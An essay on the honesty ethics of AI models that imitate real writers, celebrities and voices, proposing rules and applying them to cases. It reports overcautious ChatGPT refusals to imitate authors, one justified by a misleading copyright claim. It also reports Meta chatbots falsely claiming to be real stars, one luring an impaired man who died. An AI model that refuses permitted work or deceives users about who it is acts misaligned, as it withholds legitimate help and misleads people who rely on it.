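The case is easy when a supplier actually knows of the deception. The US Supreme Court considered a harder case in *Inwood v. Ives* (1982), in which some pharmacists had put a brand's name on generic drugs whose capsules looked like the brand's. The court said that a manufacturer shares responsibility if it intentionally encourages others to mislabel its product, or if it continues to supply someone whom it knows "or has reason to know" is doing so. This rule of trademark law seems a reasonable moral rule too. Under it, a supplier isn't at fault merely for foreseeing that some customer will be dishonest. Otherwise Myatt would have been at fault from his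 first advertisement, and so would the shop that sold him the paint.

A language model mostly has to go by what the user tells it. It has no reason to suspect a user who wants a Marsh column for an office quiz, but a user who wants one "so her editor thinks she has filed early" has described the fraud. A less clear case is a user who asks for a column with no jokes in it and a covering email to the editor that begins "It's Ada". This user hasn't mentioned a plan, but it's hard to think of many honest uses for the email.

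The company can know things that no single conversation reveals. Suppose that every week thousands of users upload a few of a relative's messages and ask for a new one in the same style, saying that the relative has lost her phone and needs money. Any one of these users might be a novelist, but the company can see that they aren't all novelists. It then has reason to know that people are using its product to deceive, even if the model can't detect this from a single request. The company also chooses how to advertise, and a service that promises "Marsh columns her own editor couldn't spot" is encouraging people to fool the editor.

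One argument against giving suppliers much responsibility is that precautions mainly burden honest users. A fraudster can hide his purpose or use a freely downloadable model, while a parodist who explains what she is doing may be refused. This is a good reason not to refuse every imitation of a living writer. The argument is weaker for cloned voices, because a few seconds of speech can persuade someone to send money, and requiring proof of the speaker's consent would prevent little honest work.

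Suppliers can also face lawsuits when users take the last step. The app Reface lets people put their own faces into videos and images of celebrities, and the reality-television contestant Kyland Young sued its maker, Neocortext, for using his likeness. According to Bloomberg Law's *Novel AI Face-Swapping App Challenge Can Resume in Federal Court* (2024), an appeals court let the case continue because Young had plausibly alleged that Neocortext knowingly used his name or likeness. The court hadn't decided whether he was right, and his claim concerns control of his identity, not deception. But Reface had a searchable database of clips, and a company that supplies the clips can less easily claim that everything was the user's idea than one whose user typed in a name unprompted.

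### Ghostwriters and the user's own style

Few people think ghostwriters are accomplices in a false attribution. But ghostwriters know from the start that someone else will sign the work, so they might seem to be accomplices every time if we judge them by the standard under which Myatt is guilty.

Goffman's roles help explain why. A minister who adopts a speechwriter's draft is the principal, which is the role the audience relies on the minister to fill. A ghostwriter takes part in a deception when the audience relies on the signatory to have written the words. Someone who writes a teenager's university application essay is more to blame than Myatt was at first, because she knows whom the essay will mislead and about what.

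A model that writes in the user's own style for the user to sign is a kind of ghostwriter. Bukingolts calls this "delegation to digital self", since the operator and the target are the same person. Marsh's complaint doesn't apply, because nobody has imitated a style without permission. If a shop owner has a model draft emails to her suppliers in her usual brisk style, then reads and sends them, the emails are her assertions, and the suppliers lose nothing by not knowing who drafted them.

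A student who asks a model for an essay "that sounds like me" may want to pass it off as his own to a teacher who has read his earlier work. The teacher would probably question an essay in generic machine prose, and imitating the student's style removes that clue. So imitating someone at his own request can be more deceptive than imitating nobody.

It also matters whether the user reads the text. Suppose the shop owner lets the model answer 200 customers a day and never looks at the replies. She is still responsible for any promise of a refund in them, as Air Canada was. But if one of them includes "I was so sorry to hear about your mother", the customer will wrongly believe that the owner had heard about the mother.

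In setting D, the model ghostwrites for Marsh without her knowledge. The usual defence of ghostwriting, that the named author has adopted the words, doesn't apply because Marsh has never seen them.

### Products that supply the false impression

In the cases so far, someone obtained an honest imitation and then used it to mislead other people. Some products have instead misled or confused their own users about who was speaking.

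*Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission* (Reuters, August 2025) described dozens of chatbots on Meta's platforms that used the names and likenesses of stars including Swift, Anne Hathaway and Selena Gomez. Users had made many of them with a Meta tool, but a Meta employee had made at least three, including two "parody" versions of Swift. Reuters tested the bots for several weeks. The bots' replies often included claims to be the real stars and suggestions to meet, and routinely included sexual advances.

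Meta's rules prohibited "direct impersonation", but its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the characters were acceptable so long as the company had labelled them as parodies. Reuters found some without labels. Even with a label, a user might read "parody" on a bot's profile and then see it claim in the chat to be the actual singer. The *Evening Standard*'s readers also got conflicting messages about Alan Clark, but a suspicious reader could go back and find Peter Bradshaw's name, whereas a user who asked one of Meta's bots for the truth might well have got a false answer.

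Users and Meta share responsibility for the bots that users made, because the user chose the celebrity and Meta supplied the tool and ran the platforms. No outside user shares the blame for the employee's bots. Stone said the employee had made them for product testing, but people had interacted with her bots more than 10 million times. That figure includes bots of characters who weren't celebrities, and it doesn't show how many people believed they were talking to Taylor Swift. Many were probably playing along. Meta removed the employee's bots soon after Reuters began testing them.

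Meta had earlier tried a version with the celebrities' cooperation. Fortune (2023) reported that its AI characters looked exactly like celebrities but had other names, such as "Billie" for Kendall Jenner's, and that Meta compared them to actors playing roles in a film. Jenner's participation dealt with the objection about permission, but it couldn't ensure that users understood the character was a performance. Reuters later reported that a 76-year-old man with cognitive impairments had fallen and died on his way to meet a chatbot that had invited him to New York, a variant of the persona Meta had created with Jenner. He evidently believed he was going to meet a real person.

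Grammarly's Expert Review used real people's names but hardly imitated their style. Grammarly, a writing assistant, launched the feature for paying customers in August 2025. The journalist Julia Angwin's *Class Action Complaint* (2026) against Grammarly's owner, Superhuman, describes what customers saw. The software displayed "finding experts to review your piece" and then "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin", with a short biography. Comments such as "Sharpen the opening" appeared under her name beside the customer's text. Angwin alleges that Superhuman designed the tool to make customers believe she was giving them feedback, or at least had some connection with it.

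Superhuman can point to some honest signals. A customer who clicked on a comment learned that the suggestion was "inspired" by the expert. Bonifield adds in *Grammarly's sloppelganger saga* that the side panel contained a subtle disclaimer of affiliation or endorsement, though the experts' names also appeared with a check mark like those on verified accounts. A commenter on Language Log's *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice* argued that "inspired by" conventionally means that the named person didn't authorise the work. People in publishing may read it that way, but a student who has just watched the software find experts might not.

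The company's chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, said that Grammarly was only attributing ideas to the people whose published work had suggested them. Nilay Patel, an editor at The Verge whose name had also appeared in the tool, replied, "You just made something up and put my name on it." Patel seems right. An attribution reports something a person said or wrote, which readers can check, but Bonifield found that the tool's source links were often broken or led to unrelated articles.

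The advice also often differed from what the named people would say. In *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will and I hate it*, the technology journalist Casey Newton found that the comments credited to his friend Kara Swisher were nothing like the blunt and funny ones she gives him. So a product that displays someone's name can falsely attribute words to them even when the imitation is unconvincing. A bad imitation may even harm the named person more than a good one. According to the Authors Guild's *Authors Are Suing Grammarly*, one suggestion under Angwin's name was to add an anecdote about a fictional person, and she said that doing so could end a journalist's career.

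Angwin learned about this from a news article. In an essay that Language Log quotes, she accused Superhuman of "selling a deepfake of my mind". The company first offered to let experts opt out by email, then disabled the feature on 11 March 2026, the day she sued. Mehrotra apologised, though the company says Angwin's legal claims have no merit. By October, Poets & Writers' *When AI Means Artificial Identity* (2026) was advising writers on how to protect their names and reputations.

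Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, asked whether Expert Review was worse than an ordinary chatbot, which will edit a draft "the way Casey Newton would" on request. He thought it was, because Grammarly had turned something every model can do into a product and charged for it, but the difference was smaller than he would like. The two also differ in who supplies the name. A chatbot user who asks for Newton's style knows that Newton isn't there. Expert Review's customers couldn't choose a particular reviewer, so they had to work out what it meant when the company's software selected a name to put on the advice.

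## Honesty rules for models that write or speak as real people

AI companies restrict imitation, but often for reasons that have little to do with honesty. In July 2026, ChatGPT began refusing requests much like the one in setting A. A user who asked for fiction in Stephen King's style was instead offered "the hallmarks of atmospheric, character-driven horror and small-town dread," according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT has quietly stopped writing like your favourite author* (2026). Granting the request wouldn't have deceived the user, because someone who asks for an imitation of King knows that King didn't write it.

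### Refusals to imitate named authors

On 15 July the research outlet No Latency published an audit of five chatbots, based on 35 test responses. The audit found that ChatGPT refused to imitate living authors but still imitated dead ones, including some who had died recently. By 27 July, when the technology site Ars Technica ran its own tests, ChatGPT also refused to imitate dead authors. Slashdot's *ChatGPT Starts Blocking Direct Requests To Copy an Author's Style* quotes the Ars Technica report, whose examples include the living authors J.K. Rowling and Amy Tan and the dead authors Charles Dickens and Ernest Hemingway. A day later, Moon (2026) reported refusals for both groups in *ChatGPT is now refusing requests to write in famous authors' styles*.

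The other four chatbots in the audit had no common policy. Perplexity refused to imitate living authors, as ChatGPT did. Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot wrote the imitations but added caveats about originality, and Google's Gemini wrote them without caveats. The audit averaged seven responses per chatbot, which is enough to show that the companies disagreed but not how reliably each chatbot followed its own policy. One Slashdot commenter remembered Claude declining to imitate an author right after it had written a story in that author's style. That is only an anecdote, but an audit this small could easily miss such inconsistency.

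OpenAI didn't answer Ars Technica's request for comment, so outsiders have to guess at its reasons. When the technology site Engadget asked for a mystery in Agatha Christie's style, ChatGPT replied that her "works are still under copyright". The Next Web concludes that OpenAI had moved the boundary from living authors to authors whose work is still in copyright. Dickens doesn't fit that account, because he died in 1870 and his novels have long been free to reprint. Copyright is still the most likely motive. One of the authors' lawsuits against OpenAI cites the model's "uncanny ability" to produce text like theirs. Copyright doesn't protect style itself, but an imitation can infringe if it becomes "substantially similar" to an existing work. A chatbot that declines to write in an author's "exact style" is less likely to produce such an imitation.

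The refusals are poorly targeted as protection against deception. Hajdari points out in *Copyright win* that a user might get around them by describing an author's style without naming the author. Someone planning a fraud has more reason to do this than someone writing a birthday poem. A refused user may still get a usable imitation. When the magazine Fast Company asked for a piece in John Steinbeck's style, ChatGPT declined but then wrote, unasked, a 750-word Depression-era story based on his "broader qualities". A user could put Steinbeck's name on that story, though early tests suggested that such substitutes read flatter than the originals.

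All these reports date from July. ChatGPT's boundary had just moved within two weeks, without an announcement, so it could easily have moved again by December, in either direction.

The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, goes further than any of the chatbots. Its guidance, according to The Next Web, asks writers not to use AI to imitate what is distinctive about another writer's style or voice. The accompanying warning is again about legal risk, in this case claims for infringement and unfair competition. Read literally, the guidance would apply even to a modern Proust who used a model for his parodies and published them under his own name.

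### What the companies' written rules cover

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* lists "Respect creators and their rights" as a rule in the first version, from May 2024. OpenAI was referring to intellectual property rights. In the December 2025 version, The Next Web found no rule against imitating an author's style in text, although OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 3 already declined to copy living artists. The refusals therefore seem to have come before any published rule that would explain them.

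In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a version built around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Honesty here requires the model to be truthful about what it knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about. That plainly forbids ChatGPT from telling a user that it is Ada Marsh. It less clearly covers the readers in setting C, who find the pool column unsigned on her usual site, because ChatGPT never told them anything. Harm minimisation and care come closer to covering this case. Harm minimisation includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of what a model does, and care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected, including Marsh.

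Newsroom America mentions no new rule on impersonation or authors' styles. OpenAI retired most of the Spec's guidance on style, but that guidance was about how ChatGPT itself should sound, so its removal doesn't show whether the July refusals continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice, so the older text is a fair guide to OpenAI's thinking.

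OpenAI's most direct rule on impersonation applies to users rather than models. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid using its services for "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation". They also forbid using a person's likeness, including their voice or a photorealistic image, without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". Both rules are about deception, so OpenAI appears to have separate policies on imitation, one for users that concerns honesty and one for ChatGPT that probably concerns copyright.

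Anthropic's constitution for Claude starts with honesty and distinguishes sincere assertions from performative ones. Under that distinction, Claude can write a column in Marsh's style on request without being dishonest, which is consistent with its behaviour in the July audit. The distinction applies only within the conversation, so any protection for someone who reads the column a week later has to come from other parts of the document.

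### Seven rules and their premises

The arguments about forgery, permission, labels and responsibility support rules that differ from both companies' practice. Each argument depends on a premise that a critic could reject.

| Premise | Rule for the model |
|---|---|
| Someone who asks for an imitation knows what it is. | Treat imitation on request as a performance. It needs no disclaimer in the chat. |
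| A performance excuses a false statement only while both sides know it is a performance. | Never claim to be the person imitated, or confirm it, when someone sincerely asks. |
| A byline, signature or quotation tells readers whose words they are reading. | Don't attach a real person's name to invented words in any of these ways unless the frame is open. |
| Readers may know that someone didn't write a text and still think it gives that person's views. | Frame invented opinions more clearly than a borrowed manner. |
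| A frame helps only the people who receive it. | If the frame will foreseeably be lost, put a signal in the work itself or decline. |
| Cloned voices are hard to detect, and private people have few ways to correct a fake. | Take more care with voices and with private people. |
| People who adopt words as their own answer for them. | Write freely for people in their own style, unless readers rely on their having written the words unaided. |

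### Performance and the sincere question

Many authors would reject the permission to imitate on request. A model that can produce a passable imitation of Atwood for a few dollars may take readers from her, and Robert Brauneis, a law professor whom Slashdot quotes, observes that nobody could previously imitate a writer's personal style so well or so cheaply. This complaint is serious, but it is about lost work, and the user who asked for the imitation isn't deceived. A company may have good commercial or moral reasons to decline such requests, and its model should then give those reasons. When ChatGPT refused to imitate Christie's style, it suggested that copyright was the obstacle. US law generally doesn't protect style, so the refusal was arguably more misleading than the pastiche would have been.

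A Slashdot commenter drafted a better refusal, in which ChatGPT says that copying King too closely "would be unethical" because his distinctive qualities belong to him. This version at least gives a moral reason openly, but it assumes that people need someone's permission to imitate their manner, and that view is weakest for prose.

The rule about sincere questions can be hard to apply because a model may not be able to tell whether a question is sincere. A user who is writing a play with the model might type "Are you truly Ada Marsh?" as a line of dialogue. The earlier conversation usually helps. Someone who set up the role-play an hour ago knows the answer, while someone who has opened a chat with a ready-made "Ada" may not. If the model is still unsure, it should step out of the role for a sentence. This delays the playwright by a few seconds, whereas staying in the role when the question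 is sincere can do much more harm, as the Reuters report of a man who set out to meet a chatbot persona suggests.

Businesses might want an exception for confidential arrangements, and there is a precedent. In the October 2025 version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) told its models to refuse to answer rather than lie about confidential instructions, for example when a user asks whether the instructions contain the word "delve". OpenAI allowed a lie only as a last resort, to protect information explicitly marked as confidential or when the user was clearly acting in bad faith.

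A model writing as a real person must say no when a reader asks whether it is that person, and whoever built the persona shouldn't be able to switch that answer off. Suppose a reader asks a model imitating a columnist named Ada, "Is this really Ada?" If the model replies that it can't discuss that, the reader will probably assume Ada is being discreet and keep believing she is the one writing, perhaps more firmly than before.

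### Names, quotations and opinions

A rule against writing false bylines won't stop a user determined to deceive, who can add "by Ada Marsh" to a finished column in about two seconds. But it keeps the model from writing the false statement itself, and it helps with careless users, who may paste a whole draft into a website without thinking about the byline. Parodists lose little, because the model can still use the name when the piece is openly presented as an imitation. Proust could put Flaubert's name at the head of a piece because his own was on the book.

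Invented quotations need the strictest treatment because they are what people copy, and they have no room for the signals that mark a parody, such as a title or repeated jokes. The danger also arises when nobody has asked for an imitation. A user who wants a news article about the pool may ask the model to "add some quotes", and the model can easily invent one and attribute it to Marsh. It should instead leave a gap marked "quotation to come" or quote something she has actually said.

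Under the separate rule for opinions, a model can still answer "What would Marsh say about the pool?", and people learn a lot from trying to argue as someone else would, but the answer needs a different frame. "In the style of Ada Marsh" is enough for her lists and sudden stops, because anyone can compare them with her public work. Readers can't check her view of the pool this way, since she has never given one. A model can explain that Marsh hasn't written about the pool, but that she fought the closure of two libraries because of the harm to poorer families, so she would probably oppose the sale. This gives the reader a guess with reasons, which is more useful than a confident 700-word imitation.

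That sort of hedging would ruin fiction and parody. The model can instead exaggerate the opinion until no one would believe it is real, or say at the start that the opinions are made up.

### Work that will lose its frame

The most contestable rule is the one about frames that will foreseeably be lost. Anyone can copy any text, so a strict reading would require a signal in everything, including a limerick for a colleague's birthday. The model also has access only to the conversation. OpenAI said in 2025 that scams and spam are similarly hard to address through the model's behaviour, because they depend on what people do with a text after the model has written it. It relies mostly on its monitoring systems to deal with them. It also tells the model to assume the best when a user's intention is unclear, and never to question users about their intentions in order to decide whether to refuse.

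The rule is workable despite those limits if "foreseeably" means that something in the conversation indicates the loss. The user may say where the text is going ("I'm sending this to her paper tonight") or request a form meant for strangers to copy, such as a press release. The user may also ask the model to remove the signals.

The model can learn a user's intention without asking by putting a signal in the column, such as an opening sentence that admits the imitation, and seeing what the user does. Most people will keep the sentence or cut it for reasons of taste. But if the user replies, "Lose the opening, it has to look like she wrote it," they have shown that they want readers to believe the column is hers.

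A signal within the text that it is an imitation may be clumsy, and it is no more certain to change readers' beliefs than a label above the text. Declining is sometimes better than writing a column that is part joke and part fraud. But where either a signal or a refusal would prevent deception, a signal still lets honest users have the imitation, whereas the July refusals withheld it from everyone who used the author's name.

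### Voices and private people

Cloned voices deserve more care because listeners are nearly as likely to accept a clone as a genuine recording. In its Spec of October 2025, OpenAI addressed this by limiting its speaking models to preset voices. A model could change its tone, pace or vocabulary "within the range of how a human would be able to modulate their voice". The limit to preset voices is stricter than honesty requires, since it rules out a clearly announced clone of someone who has agreed to it. The allowance for modulation may also be slightly too lax, because a voice can imitate a particular person while staying within human range, as Stephen Carter's did when he imitated Tom Waits. A rule against deception should depend on whether the result sounds like a particular person, whatever method produced it.

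The extra care for private people reverses ChatGPT's approach in July. The tests concerned famous authors, and one Slashdot commenter asked whether "all the rest of us", including up-and-coming writers, could be copied. If the motive was copyright litigation, attention to famous authors makes sense, because they have publishers and lawyers. Concern about deception is a reason to start with private people. A false message from somebody's sister may reach only one reader, who acts on it before the sister hears of it, whereas a false Stephen King story will reach thousands of readers who know his work, and his publicist can deny it within hours.

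Famous people are imitated far more often than private people, and a politician's fake speech can do more damage than a sister's fake text. These are reasons to take care over what a public figure appears to say, as the rule on opinions already requires, but they don't show that a private person needs less protection. A model can usually recognise the private case, because it can't imitate how your sister writes until someone uploads her messages. The upload is a reason to look at what the request is for.

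### Writing in the user's own style

Imitating a person's style is much less of a problem when that person asks for it. It is still deceptive if readers rely on the person having written the text. OpenAI's ban on using its services for academic dishonesty fits this limit, because a teacher relies on the student having written the essay.

Condolence letters are a harder case because their recipients value the writer's effort. But people who struggle to write have always copied from books of sample letters, and it seems harsh to deny them help. A model can draft the parts that matter least to the recipient and leave a gap for a memory of the dead person that only the writer could supply. It shouldn't fill the gap itself, because an invented memory would be worse than no letter.

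### A Dickens pastiche

Suppose a user asks for the opening of a Christmas story about a broadband engineer, in the style of Charles Dickens. The user has asked for a performance, no one would mistake the story for Dickens's real views on broadband, and later readers can tell from the subject that he didn't write it. The request therefore satisfies all seven rules. Ars Technica found that ChatGPT was stricter in late July and declined to imitate Dickens directly. Neither honesty nor copyright explains that refusal.

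The same user might ask for "a Dickens quote about Christmas" to print on a mug, and accept an invented one. The invented line is harmless in itself, but the model should decline to write it or offer a real quote. It is less acceptable than a whole invented chapter because the mug has no room for a note saying that the line is an imitation. People who see the mug will believe that Dickens wrote the line, and some will post it online, where it can eventually reach speechwriters.

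Whether a model should write a "newly discovered letter", signed and dated 1851, depends on how the letter will be used. The model can write one for a murder-mystery party and include a clue in the text that it is fake, which the guests would probably enjoy. It should refuse to write one for an auction listing.

### An email in a manager's style

An office worker gives an AI model ten emails from her manager, Helen, and asks it to write another in Helen's style, telling the finance department to change a supplier's bank details. She may be committing fraud, or she may be Helen's assistant, who drafts such messages every day for Helen to check and send. A rule that treated every assistant as a criminal would be unacceptable.

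This case is easier than it looks because it involves bank details. Finance staff rely on such a message really coming from Helen, and a mistake could cost the company a great deal of money. The model can write the instruction in plain business prose, without her name, for Helen to approve. A fraudster then doesn't get the feature most useful to him, a message that sounds like Helen, while an honest assistant gives up only the brisk tone.

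If the worker wants a message about moving Thursday's meeting, the model should write it in Helen's style and assume she will see it before it goes out. Assuming good faith is reasonable when little depends on it. If the worker wants a spoof email for Helen's leaving party, a subject line such as "My final demands" and one absurd request will usually be enough to show that it is a joke.

OpenAI's published policies ban impersonation outright, so they are at least as strict about the fraud as these rules. But the ban lets OpenAI close an account afterwards, when the supplier's money may already be gone. Under these rules, the model should be cautious while it is writing, when it can see the warning signs in the request.

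### A chatbot of a living philosopher

Suppose a university uses a living philosopher's books to build a chatbot that answers students' questions as she would. If she agreed, as Dennett did to the model of him, the question of permission is settled. A notice telling students that the answers come from a model can't replace her consent, but whether students are deceived still depends on whether they get that notice.

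The students need to know at the start that they are talking to a model, and if anyone sincerely asks whether the philosopher is typing, the chatbot must say she isn't. Students are most likely to be misled about her philosophy. Suppose she has written three books on promises and nothing on euthanasia. The chatbot will answer questions about euthanasia as fluently as questions about promises, and a student may cite its answer in an essay as her position. Experts on Dennett identified his real answers only about half the time, so they would have trouble catching this, and a second-year student is unlikely to.

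The chatbot should therefore label each answer as something the person it imitates wrote, with a citation, something that follows from what she wrote, or the model's guess. A teacher might object that this ruins the exercise, because students learn from arguing with a person. The designers could therefore keep the conversation in character and put the labels in the margin. That would be less lifelike, but without the labels a student might cite the model's guess about euthanasia as her view.

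OpenAI's usage policies seem laxer on this point. They forbid impersonation, as well as using a person's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse authenticity. A clearly labeled text chatbot doesn't confuse anyone about who is writing, so it would probably comply even if it invented half of her ethics.

### A eulogy in a dead parent's voice

A daughter asks a model to write a eulogy for her father's funeral as if he were speaking: "Well, you all came, which is more than you did for my sixtieth." Some of the mourners may think he wrote it himself, since people do leave letters to be read out after their death.

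The daughter can prevent that by beginning, "I've tried to write this the way Dad talked." This disclosure suits a funeral because it is part of the tribute, and most mourners would like the eulogy better for it. "This text was generated by an AI model" would be out of place. Whether she should also mention the model depends on what the mourners rely on, which is that she means what she says. If she chose the stories and stands by every line, she has adopted the words as a minister adopts a speech.

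Invented opinions are more dangerous than invented jokes. A model asked for a moving ending may have the father forgive his estranged brother, who is in the audience and may believe for the next twenty years that he was forgiven. A careful model would leave the forgiveness out unless the daughter says it happened, and would tell her why. A disclosure at the start doesn't solve this, because the brother could reasonably think she was passing on something her father had told her.

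If the daughter wants to play the eulogy in a clone of her father's voice, the effect on the mourners will be stronger and harder to predict. Announcing the clone beforehand prevents deception, but his widow may still not want to hear him again, so the daughter should ask the close family first. A model limited to preset voices, as in OpenAI's 2025 Spec, couldn't make the recording. That would spare the widow but deny the recording to a family who all want it.

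### An unsigned op-ed

A user asks for a 700-word column in Ada Marsh's style arguing for the sale of the swimming pool, to run unsigned on the site where she usually publishes. This is setting C with the plan stated in advance. The model has enough information to tell that readers will never see the request, that the site will lead them to associate the column with Marsh, and that the column attributes to her an opinion she hasn't expressed. It should offer to open the column with a statement that Marsh wasn't involved, or to argue for the sale in another style. If the user rejects both options, it should decline.

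Anyone may imitate the person's manner, and the argument is legitimate, but many deceptions combine things that are innocent separately, so the model can be right to refuse the combination. For example, an actor can wear a police uniform on stage, and someone in ordinary clothes can stand at a motorist's window, but a civilian who stands there in the uniform deceives the motorist.

If a user asks for the same column without mentioning where it will go, the model should write it, though it might note that Marsh hasn't taken a position. The rules will therefore miss every user who doesn't mention the plan, and in those cases the responsibility lies with whoever publishes the column.

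OpenAI's practice in July was both stricter and laxer than this. A ChatGPT that treated Marsh like the authors in the tests would have declined both requests, because both contain her name. A user who asked instead for long lists, sudden stops, rudeness about mayors and an ending on what something cost might have got the column even after mentioning the site. A refusal that depends on the name can miss the destination, which is what makes the column deceptive. (The usage policies also bar political campaigning and lobbying, which might catch a column aimed at a council vote, but they would catch it in any style.)

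### A satirical speech by a politician

A user wants a satirical speech in which the mayor of Marsh's town announces that the swimming pool will stay open but that the council will remove the water, which accounts for most of the running costs. The mayor hasn't agreed to this and never would, but his consent isn't needed, because requiring it would end political satire.

The speech attributes an invented policy to a real official, so it needs a clear frame, and the joke supplies only part of one. Councils have done odder things to save money, and a reader who sees only the sentence about running costs may believe it. The model can make the speech harder to misquote by keeping every paragraph absurd and choosing a title that nobody could mistake for a press release. It should be wary if a user wants the speech toned down until it is merely embarrassing. A short, plausible confession such as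 "We always intended to sell to my brother-in-law" is no longer recognizable as a joke, and presenting it as a quotation amounts to accusing the official of corruption.

Satirists can object that deadpan is a respectable form and that a signal in every paragraph makes for bad comedy. They are right when the speech is for a magazine whose readers expect jokes, and the model can use fewer signals if the user says it will appear there. The signals need to be clearer on social media, where readers may see the speech between two real announcements from the council.

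Copyright gives a company hardly any reason to refuse this parody, since a politician's way of talking isn't a body of work that he licenses. OpenAI's usage policies ban impersonation, political campaigning and election interference. An open parody isn't impersonation, but a speech that an opponent commissions for the last week of a campaign could break the ban on campaigning even if it is labelled "parody". That is stricter than honesty requires, because voters who recognise a joke haven't been deceived, whoever paid for it. In an audio version, people who never saw the title would hear the line about the water in the mayor's cloned voice, so the recording should begin by saying that the speaker isn't the mayor.
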